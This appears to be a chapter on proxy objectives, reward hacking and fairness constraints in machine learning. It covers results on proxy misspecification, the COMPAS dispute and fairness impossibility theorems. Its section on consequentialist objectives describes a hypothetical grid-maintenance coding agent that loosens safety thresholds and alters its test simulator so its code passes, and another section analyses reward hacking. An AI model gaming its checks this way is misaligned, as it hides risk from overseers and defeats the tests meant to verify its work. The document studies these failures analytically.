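Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited harm. It connects two statements, and each is true exactly when the other is:

- For every level of utility u, the set of states with R(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every level u, every proxy that omits something, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that if the floor b_k is below B, full optimisation brings utility down to u or lower.

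A compact set includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Here, compactness means that if you push any attribute far enough up or down, the resulting state is either impossible or worse than u.

Compactness leads to harm because, for any utility level u, it guarantees that one of the states with at least that much utility has the highest proxy value. If the floor is low enough, the robot can move from that state to a new one by lowering an omitted attribute and raising one in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than every state with utility u or more, so a robot that fully optimises the proxy must end up below u. Since u can be any number, the loss has no limit if the floor is low enough.

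The four-attribute example satisfies the compactness condition, because the limit on the sum of squares already keeps every attribute between −10 and 10. It fails the floor condition because C and D cannot go below 0, so with A and B in the proxy, utility cannot end below 14.1.

Lowering the floor would not change this. The robot would still stop at 0, because pushing diversity below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them (the square of −3 is 9). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their recommender meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but the model assumes that R rises with every attribute, and a sum of squares does that only above 0.

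A small change to the resource limit makes the loss unlimited. Suppose that positive values still use up resources equal to their square, but each unit that an attribute falls below 0 frees one unit of resources. Suppose also that the proxy omits only well-being, which can fall as low as −200. The robot then lowers well-being to −200 and has 300 units to use on the other three attributes, enough to raise each to 10. The proxy rises from 17.3 to 30, while utility falls from 17.3 to 30 − 200 = −170. Even a floor of −1.5 would leave utility slightly below its starting level of 16.

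Checking compactness directly can be hard, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a simpler test in their Proposition 1. The set is compact if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, resource use always rises with each attribute at no less than some minimum rate, and each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. The sensitivity condition is a form of diminishing returns, in which the more revenue the system produces, the less another unit is worth relative to the resources it uses.

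Without diminishing returns, omitting a dimension may never reduce utility. Suppose utility is A + B and the resource limit is A + B ≤ 10. A robot that maximises only A will reduce B to its minimum, however low that is, but each unit taken from B becomes a unit of A, so utility stays at 10.

### Does fairness fit the model?

Fairness could be one of the attributes, measured as the negative of the group gap so that higher is better. Switching from rule F to rule M then raises accuracy by 0.5 points and lowers fairness by 25 points. For people who would accept up to w points of extra error to remove one point of gap, M is worse whenever 25w is more than 0.5, or w is above 0.02. Someone who cares exactly fifty times as much about a point of accuracy as about a point of fairness would therefore be indifferent between the rules, and anyone who gives fairness more weight would choose F.

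When fairness is measured this way, though, the loss from one set of decisions is at most 100w, because two error rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points. The part of Theorem 2 about arbitrarily low utility therefore doesn't apply to a group gap. It could still apply to the consequences of the decisions, such as what happens to patients who miss out on care, if those have no comparable limit.

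A more serious problem for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is that fairness does not always compete with accuracy. As described earlier, a rule with no group gap may be as accurate as M. Their model excludes such ties because the robot in it can always give up a little fairness and use the freed resources to gain accuracy. The health care algorithm does not fit the model either, since a better target made it both fairer and more accurate.

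Some omissions are harmless because the omitted quality improves along with the proxy. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a distinction from economics in which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Calibration seems to behave like a complement of accuracy, at least in the census models described earlier. Equal error rates can be a substitute for accuracy, as they are for rules M and F. Whether leaving out fairness does harm can therefore depend on the kind of fairness, even for the same model and data.

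Circumstances can also prevent the harm. With a smaller majority in the data, training picks rule F even without a fairness term. If optimisation stops early, as at (5, 5, 5, 5), the omitted attributes fall but people still gain overall. The system also can't lower an omitted attribute that it can't affect, which is why some general safeguards try to hold everything outside the proxy constant.

### Counting everything at the wrong rate

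A proxy that includes every attribute can still be dangerous if the weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review in which Neth praised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work but objected that they considered only proxies with something missing. A designer might also use a proxy that responds to every attribute but simplifies how people trade them off.

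The Pareto frontier is the set of states where raising one attribute means lowering another. For worlds in which the attributes can't grow or fall without limit, Cross and colleagues proved that a proxy that rises with every attribute can still drive utility down to some level η if and only if at least one state on the frontier has utility that low. Their example is a restaurant manager program that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off between them, the program could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

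In the four attributes example, (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier and has a utility of 10. A proxy can therefore increase with all four attributes and still lead the system there, well below the starting utility of 16. More ordinary mistakes do less damage. If the proxy is a weighted sum that gives revenue and engagement seven times the weight of diversity and well-being, the system ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), with a utility of exactly 16. If the ratio is higher than seven, people end up worse off than they started.

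The theorem shows only that a harmful proxy exists. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one, which would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to find. Still, a designer who adds fairness to an objective has to choose a weight as well as a measure, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that just any positive weight will be enough.

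### Rewarding the measured task less

The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem in designing pay. They showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, rewarding those tasks as strongly as possible can be a mistake. In their example, retold by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' test scores will spend more time preparing them for tests and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may be better, even though the test scores are available.

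Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to AI systems. In their model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If w is the true value of a dimension and r is the weight it has in the evaluation, the system behaves as if the dimension were worth

- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it
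- (1 − λ)w if it does not

λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much the evaluation drives behaviour instead of the designer's real goal. Wang and Huang prove that if extra effort brings diminishing returns, the dimensions the evaluation omits never get more effort than they should, and typically get less.

Suppose the teacher has ten hours to divide between test preparation and problem-solving, which are equally valuable, and the value of each is the square root of the hours she spends on it. The best division is five hours each, for a total value of 4.47. With a test-score bonus of r = 1 and λ = 0.5, she acts as if test preparation were worth 1 and problem-solving 0.5. She then spends eight hours on test preparation and two on problem-solving, and the total value falls to 4.24. If the school drops the bonus, she treats the tasks equally and returns to five hours each.

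The bonus takes three of the five hours that problem-solving should get, but total value falls by only about 5 per cent. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well in an evaluation without achieving the evaluation's purpose, and Wang and Huang call it a structural inevitability. Their conclusion assumes that effort is fixed and that no dimension benefits from effort spent on others. Even when those assumptions hold, the proof shows only that some value is lost, not how much.

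The advice to reward the measured task less is also harder to follow with a machine. A teacher on a fixed salary still has her own reasons to teach, but a hiring model trained with no reward for accuracy would learn nothing about applicants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose a milder approach for self-driving cars, where speed is easy to reward but helping traffic flow by accommodating other drivers is not. A designer might deliberately keep the reward for speed low so that the unreliable rewards for cooperation have some effect. Similarly, an employer could forgo the last fraction of a point of accuracy in a hiring model when the fairness measure is unreliable.

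### How much a safe proxy must contain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell count missing attributes, while Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (March 2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. Their answer applies to objectives that depend on outcomes rather than on the agent's actions.

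They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective is to have few power outages and code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. It scores well on both measures, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has increased.

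In the formal model, the designer fixes the proxy in advance, without knowing which outcomes will turn out to be possible. The agent knows its environment and chooses whatever course of action gives the best expected proxy score. If the result is to be at least as good as a safety threshold v, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the designer's true preferences:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

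D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

A capable agent aiming for a particular outcome has some chance of bringing it about, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the highest such chance for any outcome. q is slightly above the value people could expect if the agent optimised a goal unrelated to their preferences. D grows as q gets smaller, so a safe proxy must contain more information when most goals lead to bad results. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy has to rank enough of them highly to cover the cases where the first choices can't be achieved.

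With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, for example, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designer would have to collect at least 2.3 million choices. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion choices.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the coding agent would need far more, millions or billions of terabytes. They suppose that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. That total depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare, which the theorem does not show.

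The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that people like one outcome doesn't help predict whether they like another. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes a blackout on Tuesday will dislike one on Wednesday. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, and the agent can generalise perfectly within a cluster but not between clusters. The factor 1/p then depends on how easily the agent can reach some outcome in a cluster.

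They argue that the factor may stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. That is reasonable for narrow clusters. But a broad cluster such as "the grid keeps running safely" contains many different outcomes, and a capable agent could probably reach at least one of them in most environments. If p were one half for such a cluster, the example above would need fewer than five bits.

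The result is about agents with a vast range of possible strategies, and an ordinary hiring model has far fewer. In the example with two rules, a designer who wants F instead of M can say so with a single bit. The designer must supply much more information when they can't foresee the options. The result also assumes a proxy that never changes, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that continuing to learn people's preferences after deployment could reduce the information required.

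Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can do good with a poor proxy, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". For any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy containing that much information and a degree of restraint that together give a better expected result than acting without information. The proof also requires that some of the best uninformed courses of action turn out better than others. The recommender behaves similarly. Moderate optimisation of A + B raised utility from 16 to 20, and only further optimisation lowered it to 14.1.

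### What counts as a catastrophe

These results are hard to interpret without a scale for harm. Ending at 14.1 instead of 20 is disappointing, but few people would call it a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that theorists often compare an agent with the best possible one, but this doesn't show whether the agent missed an opportunity or did damage. Comparing it with the worst possible agent is no better for their purpose, because that agent would be malicious, and people usually fear harm as a by-product of some other goal.

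They propose two different reference points. The baseline value, V₀, is what people would have if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, V₁, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, which they formalise as the simplest possible random process that is independent of people's preferences. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₀

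At η = 0 the agent has merely failed to improve on the baseline, and at η = 1 it has removed everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. They illustrate η = 1 with the computer game Minecraft, in which a player may spend a long time building a city. If every block took a random value, there would almost certainly be no city left. There would also be none of the things the player most detests, such as buildings shaped like giant spiders for a player with a phobia, so even this result is far better than what a malicious agent would produce.

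In a simple grid world where a person gradually moves towards a desirable square, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieved 3.9 would have undone half of the benefit.

In an early version of their work on consequentialist objectives, Marklund and colleagues used a different lower reference point, which was what a maximally competent agent would achieve with a goal unrelated to human preferences. They abandoned it because it made the definition depend on what such an agent would be likely to do, which is one of the things a theory of catastrophe should establish.

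In the four attributes example, suppose that users would have stayed at 16 without the recommender, and that a world unrelated to their preferences would be worth 0. Ending at 14.1 is then about 12 per cent of the way to catastrophe. With the altered resource limit and a floor of −200, the result is −170, far below the catastrophe level of 0.

This scale can make unfair treatment look small. Suppose value is a simple sum over people who all start equally well off, and a system takes everything from one tenth of them while leaving the others as they were. Its performance is only 0.1-catastrophic. A small group has little effect on this sum, just as it has little effect on average loss, unless the preferences used to measure value already account for how value is distributed.

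## What happens when fairness is added as a constraint?

An employer can rule out M by requiring, in the model's specification, that the error rates for majority and minority applicants differ by at most 10 percentage points. This is a fairness constraint, an explicit limit on the gap between groups that the model must satisfy while it optimises its objective. Because the limit is written down, anyone with the test results can check whether a model meets it. M fails with a gap of 25 points, and F passes with a gap of 0. A rejected applicant's lawyer can also argue that 10 points is too generous, and a regulator can refuse a model that exceeds the limit.

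The check also needs little information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that eight numbers are enough for two groups and a yes-or-no decision, one for the share of people with each combination of group, decision and outcome. An auditor doesn't have to see the model or the features it uses. But situations with quite different causes can produce the same eight numbers, so the check can't distinguish between them even when people would judge one fair and the other unfair.

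A constraint is only as checkable as its wording. Ramadan and colleagues take apart a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background. Fair treatment could mean equal approval rates or equal error rates, and "financial background" could include income, employment history or address, any of which may reveal a protected attribute. They want a fairness requirement to specify

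- whom it protects
- which characteristics the system should not use to tell people apart
- which attributes it may use even if one group does worse as a result (a licensing authority may refuse a driving test to blind applicants, for example)
- which definition of fairness applies.

They plan to build software that helps engineers write such requirements and check a system's design against them, but so far they have no results. They also point out that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be audited for bias, but EU data protection law in most cases prohibits collecting the sensitive data needed for such an audit.

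### Three definitions

Let A be a person's group, Y the true outcome (1 if the person would do well) and Ŷ the model's decision (1 for accept). P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the model accepts.

Demographic parity requires the model to accept the same share of every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The four-fifths rule is a looser version of this requirement.

Hardt and colleagues repeat two older objections to demographic parity. For the first, suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and half of each group would do well. An employer could hire the 50 good applicants from one group and 50 people at random from the other, of whom about 25 would do well. The acceptance rates match, as demographic parity requires, but good applicants from the second group have only half the chance of those from the first. This could easily happen if the employer had little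 data on the second group. The second objection is that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor if the groups differ in the share of people who would do well.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead, which compares only people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The model must accept the same share of good applicants from each group, and the same share of poor ones. The employer in the example fails this test because it accepts 100 per cent of good applicants in one group and 50 per cent in the other. A perfect predictor always passes. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equal acceptance rates only among good applicants.

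Calibration concerns scores instead of decisions. If R is the score, it requires that for every score r and every group a

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

A given score must therefore mean the same thing in every group. These definitions can conflict, so the employer usually has to choose between them. The gap between M and F is a difference in overall error rates, which is another measure.

### Putting a price on the gap

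The constrained problem is to find the model with the lowest average error among those whose group gap is at most some limit c. The simplest approach is to add a penalty to the objective, so that training minimises

error + λ × gap

where λ is the price of one percentage point of gap. Rule M then costs 7.5 + 25λ and rule F costs 8, so F wins once λ is above 0.02. Below that price the penalty changes nothing. At λ = 0.01, for example, M costs 7.75 and training still picks it. A designer who doesn't know the error rates beforehand has no obvious way to choose λ.

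Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, have an algorithm find the price. They start from the Lagrangian, a standard device for turning a limit into a price:

L = error + λ × (gap − c)

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the model with the lowest L at the current λ, then raises λ if that model's gap is over the limit and lowers λ if the gap is under it. With a limit of 10 points and λ starting at 0, the algorithm first selects M and raises λ because M's gap is 25. Once λ passes 0.02, it selects F and lowers λ because F's gap is 0. Over many rounds, the mix of selected models approaches 40 per cent M and 60 per cent F. This mixture has a gap of 0.4 × 25 = 10 points and an error rate of 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.8 per cent, so it just meets the limit and makes fewer mistakes than F alone.

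The mixture is the finished model. It draws one of the rules at random for each applicant, so two identical applicants can get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues accept that some users will prefer a single fixed rule, and they offer a simpler search that produces one, though that rule may be less accurate or slightly exceed the limit.

The method is practical because finding the best model for a given fairness penalty only requires ordinary training with weighted examples. For example, the constraint might be demographic parity, with the same 90 to 10 split between the groups. If the model accepts too few minority applicants, the penalty lowers the loss for accepting them and raises the loss for accepting majority applicants. These changes have to balance across the whole population, so a reduction of 0.18 for each minority applicant goes with an increase of 0.02 for each majority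 applicant (0.1 × 0.18 = 0.9 × 0.02).

| Applicant | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Weight of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, would do well | −0.18 | 1 | 1.18 |
| Minority, would not | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Majority, would do well | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Majority, would not | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |

Rejecting a good minority applicant now counts as 1.18 mistakes, and accepting a bad one as only 0.82. The learning program doesn't need a built-in definition of fairness. It only has to handle weights, which many common programs can do. Training requires data on each person's group, but the employer doesn't need that data to use the model.

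The method can't handle calibration. It needs each constraint to apply to a fixed set of people, such as minority applicants who would do well, so that it can work out the weights before training. A calibration constraint applies to the people who receive a certain score, and that set changes with the model.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the finished model will come close to satisfying the limit on new data. The margin by which it may miss the limit depends on the number of examples from each group, and for most kinds of model it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. If there are nine times as many majority as minority examples, the margin is about three times as wide for the minority, so the guarantee is loosest for the minority, which probably needs it most.

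The tests of the method used data on incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and prestigious jobs in the Dutch census. On all but the Dutch data, nearly all the approaches compared, including older ones, could remove much of the gap with little loss of accuracy. The Dutch data had the largest relative rise in errors.

### A gap that closes only on paper

A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each in a direction that improves the objective. A small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the acceptance rate stays the same and can't show which direction is better. Designers therefore often constrain a smooth substitute, called a surrogate, such as the difference between the groups' average scores. The surrogate is a proxy for the gap in acceptance rates, so a model can satisfy the constraint while the gap remains.

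Suppose a model accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, and ten men each score 0.52 while ten women each score 0.48. The average scores differ by 0.04, which satisfies a limit of 0.05, but the model accepts all of the men and none of the women.

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) addresses this problem with a smooth curve that rises steeply at the threshold, so that a score just above it counts almost as a full acceptance and a score just below it as almost none. If every applicant's value on the curve is within γ of either 0 or 1, the real gap can exceed the surrogate gap by at most 2γ, since each group's acceptance rate can be off by γ. Khatti and colleagues give this margin as γ, which is too small. In the example with the ten men and ten women, γ is 0.48 and the real gap exceeds the surrogate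 gap by 0.96.

The remedy still worked in the researchers' experiments, which used one data set on income and another on law students. They required the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions to reach a chosen level. With an ordinary S-shaped curve, the trained models fell well short of that level. When the researchers made the curve 50 times steeper, the models closely matched the requested ratio. A third surrogate, based on the covariance between scores and group membership, was awkward to use because nobody could tell in advance which limit on the covariance would produce the desired ratio.

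On the law data, a heavier penalty for unfairness did not always make the model fairer, apparently because it also made the training problem harder to solve. Hard limits gave predictable results and reduced accuracy less than penalties did.

### Testing before release

Even when a constraint measures the right thing, a model may satisfy it on the training data and violate it on new applicants. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed algorithms that give a guarantee about new data. They named these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

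The user supplies a measure of unwanted behaviour, g, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a probability of failure, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

P(g(model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is taken over the data sets that the user might have collected, so with δ = 0.05, at most 5 per cent of them would lead to an unacceptable model. The user does not need to know how the model works. UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers' introduction for general readers, gives an example in which the user types in a formula that limits the difference between men's and women's false negative rates to 0.1.

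The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to pick a single candidate model that should perform well and pass a later test. It runs that test on the other part, using standard statistical bounds to check whether the candidate is acceptable with enough confidence. If so, it returns the model, and if not, it returns "no solution found". It tests only one candidate because a bad model could eventually pass by luck if many were tested on the same data.

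Rule F can fail the test even though it treats the groups equally. Suppose the held-out data contain 900 majority applicants and 100 minority applicants, and F makes mistakes on exactly 8 per cent of each group. The measured gap is zero, but with so few minority applicants the 95 per cent margin of error is about 5.6 points either way. F passes if the limit is 10 points, but if the limit is 5, the algorithm returns no solution.

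Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on 43,303 students in Brazil, using nine entrance exams to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. On average, three standard methods predicted grades too high for men and too low for women, and the difference between the two average errors was 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. The researchers then required a difference of at most 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence. The variants of their algorithm always found a solution and produced differences of 0.01 to 0.03, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

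A penalty could achieve something similar, but only with the right weight. With a weight of 0.1, the difference was still 0.26. A weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04, but the chance of exceeding 0.05 was greater than the permitted 5 per cent. In a separate test on simulated diabetes patients, a standard method often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials.

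In the student experiment, the algorithms reduced the gap without anyone having to know its cause, but the results do not support UMass's claim that the algorithms identified and remedied the causes of the unfairness. The constraint also treats the grades as correct, so it would not protect women if the teachers had marked them unfairly.

These guarantees require a lot of data. In an artificial hiring example, the strictest version of the algorithm needed data on about 300,000 past applicants to find a solution more than half the time. A version using approximate statistics, like the one in the student experiment, needed about 10,000. By comparison, pymetrics trained its hiring models on as few as 50 of a client's employees. When the algorithm finds no solution, the employer may keep hiring the old way, which could be less fair than the model that failed the test.

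Thomas and colleagues also compared a Seldonian classifier with Agarwal and colleagues' software and another fairness method, using five definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian methods stayed reliably within the limits for all five, while the others often exceeded them on small data sets. However, some of the limits were generous, such as the tolerance of 0.35 for equalised odds, which would permit large differences between men and women.

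The guarantee covers only the behaviour the user specifies. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address "undesirable behavior that the user never considered".

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

If training always finds the best model, adding a constraint either leaves the error rate unchanged or raises it, because every model that satisfies the constraint was already available without it. Replacing M with F raises the error rate by half a percentage point, while replacing M with an equally accurate but fairer rule would leave it unchanged.

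The argument is sound, but it assumes the label is correct. If managers underrate women, a constraint that makes a model less accurate at predicting ratings may make it more accurate at predicting ability. Similarly, a better target made the health care algorithm both fairer and more accurate.

It also assumes that the designer can't widen the choice of models. A program that applies M to the majority and F to the minority, for example, makes fewer mistakes than M and has a gap of only 3 points. Hardt and colleagues similarly argue that an employer bound by equalised odds has a reason to collect better data on the minority, because the constraint becomes easier to satisfy as predictions improve.

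Among the models a designer already has, there is often a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but it may disappear when the designer finds a better target or better information. Its size also varies widely. Khatti and colleagues imposed two fairness limits, separately and together. On the law data, accuracy was about 90 per cent in every case. On the income data, it was 81.4 per cent with one limit and 84.6 per cent with the other, but only 75.7 per cent with both.

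### Levelling down

On the income data, the model with both limits was less accurate for men and for women than the model with either limit alone. A limit on a group gap allows this because it restricts only the difference between groups, not how well either group does. Hardt and colleagues note that a model that rejects everybody satisfies equalised odds perfectly. Reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off, with no benefit to the other group, is called levelling down.

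The method that Hardt and colleagues propose for achieving equalised odds can do this. It leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its decisions afterwards, separately for each group and sometimes at random. Suppose an employer has only rule M, half of each group would do well, and M misjudges good and poor applicants equally often. The adjustment uses only the decision and the person's group, so it can't make M more accurate for the minority. The best it can do is reverse about 28 per cent of the decisions about majority applicants at random, which raises their error rate from 5 to 30 per cent. This equalises the groups' error rates without making any minority applicant better off. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) raises the same concern, that equalised odds can mean deliberately increasing false positives for some groups.

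Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in shifting the burden of bad predictions from the disadvantaged group to the employer, who can do something about them. That is reasonable if the employer responds by improving the model. Until then, the adjustment also harms majority applicants who would have done well, because it rejects many of them at random.

Limiting the error rate of the worst-off group, instead of the gap between groups, is one way to avoid levelling down. Thomas and colleagues mention such a constraint. If no group's error rate may exceed 8 per cent, both rule F and the program that applies M to the majority and F to the minority are acceptable. Training would pick the program because it makes fewer mistakes. A zero-gap constraint would force training back to F, which makes 27 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants, all on the majority, and no fewer on the minority.

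The program needs to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. Machine learning researchers usually count that as disparate treatment, a term they borrowed from discrimination law. If the employer has to use one rule for everyone and has only M and F to choose from, only F brings the minority's error rate down to 8 per cent. In that case, choosing F over M isn't levelling down, because the employer can't prevent 22 mistakes on the minority without making 27 more on the majority.

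## Can all the fairness constraints hold at once?

For most real data, it is mathematically impossible to satisfy every definition of fairness at once, however good the model, so a designer can't avoid choosing between definitions by imposing all of them. The proofs appeared during a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend.

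### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters matched 7,214 defendants to two years of later criminal records, counted a new arrest as reoffending, and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

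Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of White defendants had a score above 4 (the false positive rates). Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of White defendants had a low score (the false negative rates). ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It looked at predictive value, the share of people with high scores who go on to reoffend. By ProPublica's own count, this was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for White defendants, so a high score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

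Both comparisons were correct. Predictive value measures how likely a person with a high score is to reoffend, which is what a judge wants to know. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the false positive rate, the chance that the tool will mark him as dangerous anyway. ProPublica argued in its reply to the company that the scores look very different to defendants, particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals.

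### Why the error rates differ

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that the two findings are connected. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV be the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Since a share PPV of all flags are right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. Multiplying gives the number of people flagged wrongly, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

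FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the base rate p can still differ on the right-hand side, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose each group has 100 people, a PPV of 0.7, and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Group with base rate 50% | Group with base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
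| Reoffend and have a flag | 35 | 14 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend but have a flag | 15 | 6 |
| Predictive value | 35 of 50 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

A designer can close the gap in false positive rates only by making the tool worse on another measure. Lowering the first group's rate to 7.5 per cent while keeping its predictive value at 70 per cent would mean flagging only about nine of its 50 reoffenders and missing more than 80 per cent. Raising the second group's rate to 30 per cent instead would add 18 wrong flags and reduce that group's predictive value to 37 per cent.

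In ProPublica's data, the base rate of recidivism was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate and predictive value as White defendants would raise their false negative rate from 28 to about 70 per cent.

The identity doesn't imply that the gap in false positive rates had to be as wide as it was, because COMPAS also missed a far smaller share of Black reoffenders than White ones. If it had missed 48 per cent in both groups, with a predictive value of 59 per cent in both, the false positive rates would have been about 38 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for White defendants, leaving roughly two thirds of the gap.

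### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
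- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Call the average score x for people who will not reoffend and y for people who will. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

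In a group with a base rate of 50 per cent, x = 1 − y. In a group with a base rate of 20 per cent, x = (1 − y)/4. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0. This is perfect prediction, where everyone who will reoffend scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have other solutions. One is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't distinguish people who will reoffend from those who won't.

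If demographic parity requires groups to have equal average scores, it also contradicts calibration whenever their base rates differ, because each group's average calibrated score equals its base rate.

The conflict does not depend on how anyone computes the scores. A judge who estimated risks by hand would face it, and so would a designer with unlimited data, as long as some uncertainty about individuals remained. The theorem allows each condition on its own, but a designer usually cannot have both calibration and equal error rates.

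The base rates may be inaccurate because police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites federal figures in which police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing rather than conduct. Better data might then reduce the conflict, but nobody has a record of undetected crimes.

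ProPublica also made an error in building its two-year data set, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The error affects the predictive values but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds.

### Equal rates in diabetes screening

Having to choose one constraint is a bigger problem if none of them reliably helps the people it is meant to protect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, drawing on a more technical paper by Corbett-Davies and others, argue that popular constraints often fail to help those people. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use the example of the diabetes survey described earlier, with its screening threshold of 1.5 per cent.

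According to the model that uses race, about 85 per cent of all patients are above that threshold, but the share is larger for Asian patients than for White patients. Demographic parity requires equal screening rates, which a clinic could achieve by screening the riskiest 85 per cent of each group. This would move the threshold to about 2.5 per cent for Asian patients and 1 per cent for White patients. An Asian patient with a 2 per cent risk would then miss a test that should benefit her, while a White patient with a 1.2 per cent risk would have one that probably isn't worth his time.

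Equalising false negative rates has nearly the same effect. Among patients with diabetes, screening at the 1.5 per cent threshold misses 1.7 per cent of White patients and fewer than 0.1 per cent of Asian patients. Thresholds of 0.9 per cent for White patients and 2.5 per cent for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7 per cent, but the clinic would miss more Asian patients with diabetes.

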